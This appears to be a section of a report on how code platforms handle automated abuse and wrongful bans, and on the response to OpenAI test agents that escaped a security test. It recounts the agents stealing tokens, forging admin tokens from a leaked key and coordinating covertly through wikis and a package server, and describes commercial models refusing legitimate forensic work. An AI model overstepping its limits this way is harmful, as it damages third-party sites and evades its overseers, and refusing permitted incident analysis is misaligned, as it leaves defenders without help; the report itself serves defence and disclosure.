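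Security researchers set off keyword rules because they quote attacks. Of the 116 false matches in the keyword search by Nakibly and Babo, 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of defences. Another 53 were ordinary English phrases, such as "new instructions". Their own study would also have looked odd in GitHub's logs, because they collected 95 million issues and pull requests, hour by hour.

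Blocking such bulk readers can also deprive defenders of evidence. Kane found programs from the Hugging Face intrusion in an archive compiled by this kind of bulk reading.

### Packages and extensions removed by mistake

On 23 July 2025 npm mistakenly removed stylus, a tool for writing the style sheets that control how web pages look. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* traces this to an account that was associated with stylus and had published an unrelated malicious package. In response, npm banned everything associated with the account, including stylus. Checkmarx could not tell whether a person or a program made that decision.

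npm put an empty placeholder where stylus had been, with a notice that the package had contained malicious code. Builds that downloaded stylus from npm began to fail. Its maintainers asked for help on social media, then worked with GitHub and npm to confirm that the code had always been clean. The outage lasted about 12 hours. Checkmarx gives no count of the projects affected.

When an account publishes malware, there is good reason to check its other packages, but stylus was removed before it was checked.

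Earlier that year, Microsoft made a mistake that lasted longer. On 26 February it removed Material Theme, an extension with nearly 4 million installations that changes the colours of Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Two researchers at the company ExtensionTotal had reported malicious code in it, and a VS Code representative said Microsoft's own security researchers had confirmed the report. The stated reasons were heavily obfuscated code (made deliberately hard to read) and unreasonable dependencies, including one that could start other programs.

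SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reports that Microsoft also banned the developer, Mattia Astorino, and removed all his extensions, which had more than 13 million installations in total. Astorino said nobody had contacted him before or after the ban. He blamed an outdated dependency in the obfuscated code, which he said he could have fixed in 30 seconds.

Two weeks later Microsoft restored the account and the extensions and apologised. Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president, explained that the themes had set off several malware indicators and that the investigation had then reached the wrong conclusion. He promised a clearer policy on obfuscated code and better scanners. The security company Koi still publishes the original accusation, now with a note about the restoration.

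Microsoft's review seemed to confirm the outside report, but a second review adds little if both sets of reviewers treated the same unreadable code as evidence of malice. Asking Astorino for the readable source would have been a more independent check. The mistake was also harder to contain than one on npm, because when an extension is removed as malicious, VS Code uninstalls it from users' machines. Microsoft (2025) reported in June that it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110, but did not say how many of those removals it had reversed.

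A software bug caused a smaller npm mistake on 9 June 2026, with no detection involved. Gooding (2026) reports in *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders* that the bug gave 13 packages, with names such as "c" and "3", the kind of placeholder npm uses for packages it has taken over. npm fixed them the same day. Older versions stayed available throughout, so anyone who asked for a specific version still got it.

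### Accounts suspended by mistake

GitHub Actions uses an account of its own to start projects' automated jobs and download their components. On 26 May 2026 GitHub's automated account review suspended it. GitHub's *Incident with Actions and Pages* (2026) gives the times in UTC:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:40 | New jobs stop starting |
| 10:57 | GitHub announces that it is investigating |
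| 12:16 | GitHub restores the account, but jobs that download components still fail |
| 12:20 | GitHub exempts the account from automated review |
| 12:48 | GitHub restarts a related service that still held the old account status |
| 12:56 | Full recovery |

Every new GitHub Actions job failed for 96 minutes, though GitHub doesn't say how many jobs that was. The worst other Actions failure in May stopped 42% of jobs at its peak, according to GitHub's availability report for that month (GitHub, 2026). The suspension also hid some issues, pull requests and comments, which GitHub later restored.

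Users saw error messages about suspended accounts and worried about their own. Techzine reported that no such suspensions had taken place. The users' accounts had not been suspended, but the account that ran their jobs had.

GitHub has not explained what triggered the review. The account starts jobs for millions of projects, so a general rule based on almost any measure of activity might well have flagged it. GitHub now keeps a list of service accounts that automated systems can't suspend. This should prevent a repeat, but the list is unlikely to include any outside developer's bot.

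Another project appears to have lost its automation because of outside contributors. In *GitHub Banned All CI for Our (OSS) Org*, a first-hand account from June 2026, BlueMatt writes that GitHub disabled Actions for Lightning Development Kit, an open-source project for bitcoin payments. The ban even covered jobs that ran on the project's own machines. Some project members worked for Block, a large GitHub customer, and heard through Block's contacts that GitHub had flagged outside contributors for using Actions to mine cryptocurrency. The project waited a few more weeks for an answer on lifting the ban.

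GitHub's side of this case is not public. If the account is accurate, though, anyone could have disrupted a project by submitting a change that ran a mining program, which would have led GitHub to enforce its rule against the project.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that GitHub hid the accounts of three security professionals. One was Roelof Temmingh, who created the investigation tool Maltego and was compiling a list of research tools at the time. He and the others could still log in and edit, but nobody else could see their work. All three said they had received no warning. It is hard to be sure that these were mistakes without knowing GitHub's reasons.

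### Rate limits that blocked ordinary users

A rate limit caps how much one user can request in a given time. A service can apply it without judging whether the user is abusive, and many legitimate programs reach the limit.

In May 2025 GitHub tightened its limits for users who are not logged in, after an increase in scraping (bulk automated copying). GitHub's *Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests* (2025) covers copying repositories and downloading raw files, and much of the malware in Recorded Future's study fetched its payloads the same way. Logged-in users kept higher limits, so the change had little effect on most developers, but an old build script that downloaded a file anonymously could start failing even though nobody had changed it.

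Logged-in automation can also hit limits, since GitHub says that all of a repository's automated jobs share 1,000 requests an hour in the standard setup. A team of agents that triggered 50 jobs an hour, each making 25 requests, would need 1,250, so some jobs would fail every hour even though none was abusive.

Because of the outdated rules mentioned earlier, people who had made only a handful of requests got a "too many requests" error when they followed a link to GitHub. GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media. Its engineers then had to trace the blocked requests through several layers of infrastructure. Any of these layers could have rejected the requests, and each kept its logs in a different format. GitHub removed the rules that no longer served a purpose, but has not said how long they had been blocking people.

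### How one mistake spreads

Most people who use stylus get it as a dependency of other software. Frappe, a framework for building business software, used a plugin that depended on stylus, and a thread on its forum, *Stylus*, shows an installation failing because the package was unavailable. Frappe's developers had done nothing wrong and could not restore the package themselves. Anyone waiting for a new version of a product built on Frappe depended on stylus even less directly, and might never have heard of it.

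Some organisations blocked stylus because a public security advisory wrongly listed it as malware, so they could have lost access to it even if they had their own copy. Organisations that kept a private cache and could check the code themselves had a short outage or none. Checkmarx recommends such caches but notes that they may keep supplying a package that npm has removed for good reason.

Some effects can continue after the repair. Many projects have a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency. Gooding advised developers to check whether theirs listed a placeholder for any of the one-character packages, because a build using that file could keep requesting the placeholder after npm had fixed the package.

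A wrongful deletion can enable the kind of attack it was meant to prevent. In 2018 npm deleted the user floatdrop by mistake and restored the account 41 minutes later. In the meantime, other people published new packages under eleven of the freed names. Ten contained exact copies of the missing code and the eleventh contained text from the Bible, but any of them could have been malware, and existing projects would have installed it automatically. npm's placeholder for stylus did prevent other people from taking that name.

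A suspended account can delay security fixes. Suppose a project has a fix for a serious flaw ready at 10:50 on 26 May 2026, but GitHub Actions will not start any new jobs until 12:16. If the project uses trusted publishing through GitHub Actions, the registry accepts its releases only from that service. The project followed the advice to give up permanent tokens, so it has no other quick way to publish. A delay of nearly an hour and a half is probably tolerable, but a project that lost its automation for weeks would have to test and release every fix by hand or leave its users exposed.

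### When the evidence justifies acting

A platform can never be certain that a flagged item is abusive, so it has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability of abuse, $C$ the cost of acting against a legitimate user, and $M$ the cost of missing real abuse. If the platform acts, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, for an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. If it does nothing, the expected cost is $pM$. Acting is better when

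$$pM > (1-p)C,$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

Suppose a registry can hold a new package for an hour while someone looks at it. If a needless hold does the publisher little harm, say $C = 1$, and letting malware through does 20 times as much, the registry should hold any package whose probability of being malware is above a threshold of $1/21$, or about 5%, even if the package is probably harmless.

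Now suppose the registry is considering deleting a package that thousands of projects use. A wrongful deletion does 500 units of harm, and missing abuse does 100. The threshold is $500/600$, or about 83%.

The units don't matter, because only the ratio of the two costs affects the result. These examples differ in both costs, however, so it helps to compare two actions against the same package. Keep $M$ at 100 and suppose that the evidence gives a 30% chance of abuse:

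| Action | Cost if wrong, $C$ | Threshold | Expected cost at $p$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | 30 |
| Hold for a few hours | 5 | about 5% | 3.5 |
| Delete | 500 | about 83% | 350 |

Holding the package is clearly best. If a reviewer finds code that steals passwords, and the probability that the package is malicious rises to 95%, deleting it has an expected loss of 25, compared with 95 for releasing it. The reviewer still doesn't need to hurry to delete it, because the hold already protects users.

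This calculation assumes that a hold prevents all the harm. If half the victims had installed the package before the hold began, the hold could prevent at most 50 of the 100, and its threshold would rise to $5/55$, or 9%. A hold also achieves nothing if it ends before anyone examines the package.

The probability has to take the base rate into account. In the opening section's example, only about 8% of the flagged accounts were abusive. That is high enough for a brief hold, which has a threshold of 5%, but far too low for a suspension, which needs 83%. A scanner's score of "95% malicious" may come from a test in which half the samples were malware, and it would then greatly overstate the probability on a real registry.

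A package's popularity affects the threshold less than one might expect. If a package has ten times as many users, wrongly removing it breaks ten times as many builds, and wrongly leaving it up infects about ten times as many machines. If both harms grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same. It changes when the registry can act less disruptively, for instance by withdrawing only a suspicious new version.

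By this reasoning, npm needed strong evidence about stylus itself before removing it, but it had evidence only about one account. npm could have blocked that account from publishing, with little effect on the other maintainers, while someone compared the current files with earlier versions.

### The dispute over limits on automation

Some of the strongest demands for restrictions come from volunteers who maintain projects. An agent can write a pull request in minutes, but a person still has to review it. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes.

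*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then levelled off. Two projects accounted for 42% of the total, so the figures are a poor guide to a typical project. The count leaves out projects that close unwanted requests without labelling them, so the true number is surely higher.

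GitHub has responded with several controls, and Visual Studio Magazine (2026) lists those released up to June. In February, GitHub let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, followed by an option to restrict new issues. In August, it extended the cap to all of an organisation's projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

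Maintainers quoted in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* welcome the limits. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says they have helped the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says the project can still take outside contributions, but at a manageable level. GitHub chose these quotes for its own announcement, so they are unlikely to include complaints.

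An agent's pull requests count towards its user's cap, so someone whose five agents have each fixed a different bug may have to submit the fixes one or two at a time. Codeberg, a non-profit code host, has gone further and banned contributions generated by language models in its terms of service, according to Raskin and colleagues. The ban applies even to developers who check every line their agents write.

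Newcomers may also face restrictions because of other people's agents. In October GitHub let maintainers exempt contributors from the cap if their accounts are old enough or have had enough pull requests merged in the project. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a bot at Hugging Face's Transformers project that flags new accounts and accounts that copy many repositories in a day. Both can be signs of abuse, but an enthusiastic beginner may also fit either description.

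Pipeline Mag reports that only 4.1% of the authors in the slop study protested. Maintainers may usually have been right, but a newcomer whose first contribution is closed within a few hours may also leave without protesting. Most closures came without a reason, so authors had little to dispute. Labels can also mislead in other ways. In Raskin and colleagues' own search, 173 of the 1,959 results were false matches, some because a project used the word "slop" for something else.

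Toomore Chiang raises a different objection in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026). Chiang argues that limits on outsiders reduce the volume of contributions but don't solve the problem of trust, since the XZ Utils backdoor and the Shai-Hulud packages came from trusted accounts. Chiang thinks projects mainly lack people to review code and good control over permissions. This is a fair criticism of limits as a security measure, but most maintainers who use them do so to shorten the queue.

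Many of the maintainers who turn outsiders away are enthusiastic users of agents themselves. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects that refuse outside pull requests, partly because AI usually wrote them, and have their own agents write the changes instead. These maintainers object to reviewing work that a stranger's agent produced with almost no effort from the stranger.

A cap addresses this without anyone deciding whether a contributor is a person, an agent or an attacker. A wrongly limited contributor has to wait, so $C$ is small, whereas a ban shuts out careful users altogether. GitHub acknowledges that the cap is weak against an agent that sends one pull request to each of hundreds of projects, and is looking into controls that would work across repositories.

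Projects can also exempt automation that they trust. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes an exemption that lets a project's chosen apps or teams skip its rules silently, whereas an ordinary bypass leaves a prominent record. The exemption makes work much easier for busy bots, but anyone who steals an exempt bot's token also faces fewer obstacles and attracts less attention.

### Appeals and the duty to give reasons

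Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a hosting service to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes a user's content or suspends their account for breaking the law or the service's terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, whether the service used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision. This duty applies only if the service has the user's contact details, so someone who posts a paste without an account may get no explanation. The duty probably doesn't cover ordinary rate limits either, since those don't depend on a finding that the user broke a rule.

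Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints for at least six months and not to leave the decisions to software alone. GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* follows this closely. Users have six months to appeal, and people decide every case. If the reviewer made the original decision and wants to uphold it, a second staff member must review the appeal independently.

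Giving reasons can conflict with keeping detection methods secret. When GitHub introduced new limits on complex data requests, it wrote in *GraphQL API resource limits* (2025) that it couldn't share all the specifics without weakening its protection. But a useful explanation doesn't have to reveal a threshold. "Your account opened similar pull requests in 60 projects on Tuesday" gives a bot's owner something to check without telling an attacker anything new.

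The message that Lightning Development Kit received was much less useful. According to BlueMatt, it said that the project appeared to have taken part in prohibited activity and listed examples, none of which the project had done. The project's members could not have used the message to correct the mistake, because it didn't mention the outside contributors whose activity had caused the ban.

Users who lose an appeal can take some disputes to a certified independent body under Article 21, but its decisions are not binding. It is unclear whether developers can use this route. GitHub says only that it "might be possible" in the EU, and one of the certified bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six social media platforms and no code host, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

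Appeals uncover many mistakes on large platforms. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them directly. Independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, all of which involved Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so these figures are not error rates for moderation in general. They are also a poor guide to code hosts, where the disputed item may be a program that takes an expert to assess.

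GitHub publishes figures on the accounts and projects it reinstates, but according to its *Appeals and other reinstatements*, these figures exclude spam, phishing and malware cases. Bots and security researchers are most likely to be mistaken for attackers in those categories, so outsiders can't work out how often GitHub wrongly suspends these users.

In several of the cases above, people got help by going around the normal process. The stylus maintainers and the visitors whom GitHub blocked complained on social media, and Lightning Development Kit's members went through a large customer. Someone who runs a small bot and has no audience or corporate contact would probably wait longer. But platforms can't restore everyone who complains, since the Mythos 5 agent that tried to plant malware on GitHub also appealed its suspension.

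Faster appeals would help platforms as well as users, because a mistake does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose a wrongful removal does 10 units of harm for every hour until the registry reverses it, and missing abuse does 100. If repairs take 12 hours, as with stylus, then $C$ is 120 and the registry should be at least 55% sure before it acts. If it could correct mistakes within an hour, the threshold would fall to 9%, and it could stop more malware on early evidence.

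## Acting on a detection and warning others

Once a detector has flagged an account or a file, the platform can do anything from slowing it down to deleting it. The platform can use mild responses on weak evidence because a mistake does the user little harm. But an agent with other channels can get around most responses, and the harsher ones can destroy the records that investigators need.

### From slowing an account to deleting its files

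| Response | What it stops | Evidence it puts at risk | What an agent can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the account | Mass uploads and rapid polling | Almost none | Spread the work over more accounts |
| Require verification | Throwaway accounts | None, but it warns the agent | Use a stolen account, or a site without accounts |
| Make content private | Anonymous readers | Outside researchers lose access | Read it with a token, or post it elsewhere |
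| Quarantine | New downloads | Little, because the platform keeps the files | Publish under another name |
| Revoke tokens | Everything the thief does with them | The chance to see where the thief would use them next | Use or forge another credential |
| Suspend the account | All activity through it | Public posts that disappear with it | Open another account, or appeal |
| Delete | All access to the content | Files, edit history and sometimes logs | Post another copy |

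A rate limit can greatly reduce how much agents get done. If the link shortener in the Hugging Face intrusion had allowed each IP address 100 new links an hour, one address could have created 12,000 links in five days instead of nearly a million. At about a dozen links per program, 12,000 links would hold 1,000 programs, but the agents stored more than 80,000. However, they could have avoided the limit by sending requests through other websites' servers, as they already did with a screenshot service.

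Verifying account owners doesn't stop someone from using a stolen token, because the real owner has already passed the check. Making content private may also fail to stop an attacker who has a credential. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion describes a program that fetched commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to it. If Hugging Face had made the dataset private, the program might still have read it with the credential it used for uploading. Outsiders such as HiddenLayer, which copied two of the agents' repositories during the attack, would have lost access.

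Quarantine doesn't help machines that have already installed a package, so the registry also has to warn their owners.

Revoking a token blocks its use everywhere, and would have been most useful before the attack. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that they gave write access and shared them with the other agents. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the agents also found a credential for another service in a public archive of leaked Pastebin posts and used it. Revoking that credential would have made every copy useless, whereas deleting the original paste would have achieved nothing by then.

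Revoking credentials can also fail to keep agents out, as OpenAI found on its own package server. On 5 July, after agents had taken over the server and overloaded it, the company took it offline and revoked their credentials. It resumed security tests on 7 July, and the next day agents started a new message board that used the names of directories instead of files. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a leaked signing key in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read, and used it to make a new administrator token. Anyone with the key could keep making tokens after the old ones were revoked, so OpenAI needed to replace the key as well.

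A platform should copy the files and the logs of who read them before deleting anything. OpenAI's agents had stored tools and stolen data in someone's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI arranged to preserve those files before removing them from public view, and its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them, which led OpenAI to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

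SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that after the moderator deleted pages on DSEWiki, the researchers recovered the evidence by rebuilding the pages from the wiki's edit history. A paste site that keeps no history could lose such evidence permanently.

### The alerts that came before the damage

Hugging Face's monitoring connected signs of the intrusion while it was happening, but the alert did not page the staff on call. According to noze, several security systems had produced signals, but the alert's severity had not risen as it should have. The agents took over internal machines on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday.

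The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The speed of the response also depends on what happens if that person doesn't answer. GitLab's *Security Operations On-Call Guide* describes a system that first pages one engineer, then all the security engineers in the region after 15 minutes, a manager after 30 and a director after 45. At their pace on 11 July, the agents would take about 240 actions in those 45 minutes.

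A false alarm at night does far less harm than an intrusion, so a fairly weak signal can justify paging someone. But people who get several false alarms a night will start ignoring them. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as having had to correlate "thousands of low-signal events", so paging someone for each event would not have worked.

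At OpenAI, staff received an alert but misjudged it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a machine scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to agents taking ExploitGym, the security test that later led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not understand the message board's significance at the time. The agents reached the internet again less than two weeks later.

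The person on call therefore needs instructions on what they are allowed to do when paged. If they can pause a test without asking anyone, a mistaken pause wastes only a few hours of computing time.

### AI models that refused to help investigators

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, and first gave the work to Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models refused "a large part of that work". According to noze, their safety filters treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. Investigators have to submit the attacker's real commands and programs, so their requests can look much like an attacker's.

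Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to reconstruct the attack in hours, which it would normally have expected to take days. It ran the model on its own machines, so it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

Hugging Face doesn't regard this as an argument against safety filters on commercial models. It advises choosing and testing a model for this work before an incident. That is sensible for a company with suitable hardware, but a volunteer who runs a wiki probably has none. AI companies could help by approving incident responders in advance, so that their filters take into account who is asking.

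### Attack data that stayed online

The agents' short links stayed public for more than two months, until after the Swarm traces team sent Hugging Face the list on 21 September. The team told OpenAI three days later.

Hugging Face had revoked the exposed credentials in July, which greatly reduced the danger. The links still revealed details of its internal systems, such as the layout of its network, which are much harder to change than a token.

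The delay is understandable, since no reference to Hugging Face was visible in the links until someone decoded them. But the shortener's operator could have searched for the pattern in July if Hugging Face or OpenAI had supplied an example. It is not publicly known whether either company contacted the operator.

### Whom to warn

The issuer of a stolen token should usually hear about the theft first, because it can revoke the token within seconds. The victim needs to know what the intruder took, when, and through which machines, so that it can close the entry point and look for other damage.

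Other platforms need something they can search for, such as a message format, an account name or a few lines of code. The agent's developer needs times and internet addresses to find the run in its logs and stop it. A platform that can't tell whose agent it has detected may have to ask several developers.

Before publishing anything, the platform should send such a warning privately to people who can act on it. Otherwise, an attacker could read the announcement and use the stolen credentials before anyone revokes them.

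### How OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they had the same incident

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, according to its report, although Willison's timeline puts the contact on 16 July. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity involving its package server. The next day it warned Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

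The two companies had therefore been in contact for about three days before they compared this evidence. If Hugging Face already had the server name on 17 July, sharing it might have let OpenAI identify its agents immediately and stop them before 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes the package server, about the flaws its agents had found. It reported the first on 6 July, two days before the agents began the activity that led to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into four accounts at four services. It didn't name the services but promised to notify their owners directly.

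### What the owners of the wikis heard

On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman asked OpenAI whether it was contacting the owners of affected sites and did not get a direct answer. OpenAI had not contacted Helmut Leitner, the wiki host. Leitner held the people and organisations behind the AI responsible, rather than the AI itself, for the hours DSEWiki's operator had spent cleaning up.

OpenAI said in its statement of 5 September that the industry lacked a standard for reporting such incidents. That is a reasonable explanation for uncertainty about what to publish, but a poor one for not emailing the owner of a site that agents had edited thousands of times.

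According to Nolan, US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and fellow Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

The Wikimedia Foundation had to investigate for itself, and on 5 October it reported that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had sent its servers millions of requests. The agents had also tried and failed to exploit its public notepad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation published a list of the edits it had found, but no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

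The traffic may have contributed to a May outage of the query service for Wikidata, Wikipedia's database of facts, though the Wikimedia Foundation has not shown that the agents caused it. Half of outside queries timed out, and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). If OpenAI knew about the traffic in May, a warning then would have let Wikimedia's engineers look for a connection while the outage was recent.

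### Existing ways to share findings

Sharing detections works best for malicious packages. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, keeps a public database of them. Each report gives the package's name and affected versions in a standard format that security tools can read automatically. Mistakes can spread just as easily, as users of stylus found when an advisory wrongly listed it as malware, so the database also needs quick corrections.

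Registries have their own reporting channels, and on PyPI enough reports from trusted researchers can quarantine a package without waiting for staff.

GitHub partners with token issuers to catch leaked tokens. An issuer gives GitHub the pattern its tokens follow. GitHub searches public repositories for that pattern and sends any matches to the issuer, which can then revoke them. This works even if the thief uploaded the token, but it doesn't cover tokens in datasets on other platforms.

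OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports about customers caught using their models for attacks. Platforms can learn from these reports what to look for, but the reports usually come out after the company has banned the accounts. They also mainly cover customers' behaviour, so they were not an obvious place to report what a company's own test agents had done.

None of these channels suits a wiki full of agents' messages, which involves no package, no leaked token and no customer. The most useful thing anyone shared about the Hugging Face attack was probably the company's detailed timeline. Elastic matched each stage to detection rules in its own products. Elastic was promoting those products, but competitors could match the timeline to their own rules.

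Public incident databases are less dependable. The OECD has a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news and summarises them with AI. It has two entries for the DSEWiki incident, which began in May 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. A count based on these entries would include the incident twice, both times in the wrong year.

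### Rules and proposals for reporting incidents

The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the reports go to regulators, not to the public or the owners of affected websites. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also points out that the wiki case doesn't fit neatly into any reporting category. No US law required OpenAI to disclose it, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, wants existing transparency laws to cover such cases because voluntary disclosure has limits.

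OpenAI published its voluntary scheme on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer |

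Complex cases that involve other organisations will generally go on the slowest track. This is reasonable because a company may have to fix a flaw or revoke credentials before the details become public. But these are also the cases where somebody outside OpenAI needs to act. A separate deadline for privately warning affected sites would let them act sooner without rushing the public report.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents along with the framework. In two of them, in October and January, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user. The public learned of the earlier one about eleven months later. In a third, a model searched GitHub for exposed access keys.

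*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make, starting with its policy goal. The paper's definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm but did not. It would therefore cover the malicious pull request that Sinan Can Demir helped stop, which a system limited to actual damage might miss.

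Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues for agreed rules that are enforced uniformly, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The case for uniform rules is strong because, under a voluntary system, the company that reports the most incidents looks the least safe.

Developers could also publish the network addresses their agents use. Some already do this for their declared web crawlers, so that a site can check whether a visitor claiming to be one of them is genuine. If a public list had included training and test traffic, DSEWiki's moderator would have known whom to contact. Like signed requests, the list would not have identified agents that worked through a hijacked machine or somebody else's URL scanner. Criminals would also have no reason to publish their addresses.

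### Objections to sharing more

Attack records often contain other people's secrets, such as leaked credentials. The Swarm traces team showed Hugging Face its findings before publishing, and the company asked the team to remove usernames and repository names as well. This protected the victims but also removed information that other platforms could have searched for.

Platforms could sometimes share a hash instead. If one platform publishes the hash of a stolen token, another can check whether it has the same token, and nobody can recover a long random token from its hash. Hashing protects internet addresses much less. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can hash all of them and find the one that matches. A hash also matches only an exact copy, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack encoded their programs in hundreds of different ways.

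**Legal risk.** A company that describes what its agents did may supply evidence against itself. In August, Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident in September. According to TNW, 15 states had demanded by then that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the attack.

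Lawmakers could prevent a company's prompt private warning from being used against it in court, while leaving the company liable for the damage. Without some protection, lawyers will probably keep advising companies to say little. But too much protection would let a company avoid liability for careless testing by sending a warning.

Reuters could not reach DSEWiki's operator, and the owners of several other small sites did not reply to its messages. Some of these owners may not read warnings either, and few have time to search old logs or write incident reports, so requiring them to report would be unreasonable.

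The developer is better placed to do this work because it has the agents' logs. It could send each owner a list of the pages its agents changed, with the times and addresses, and offer to pay for the clean-up. The owner could then remove everything at once instead of searching page by page for weeks, as DSEWiki's moderator did.
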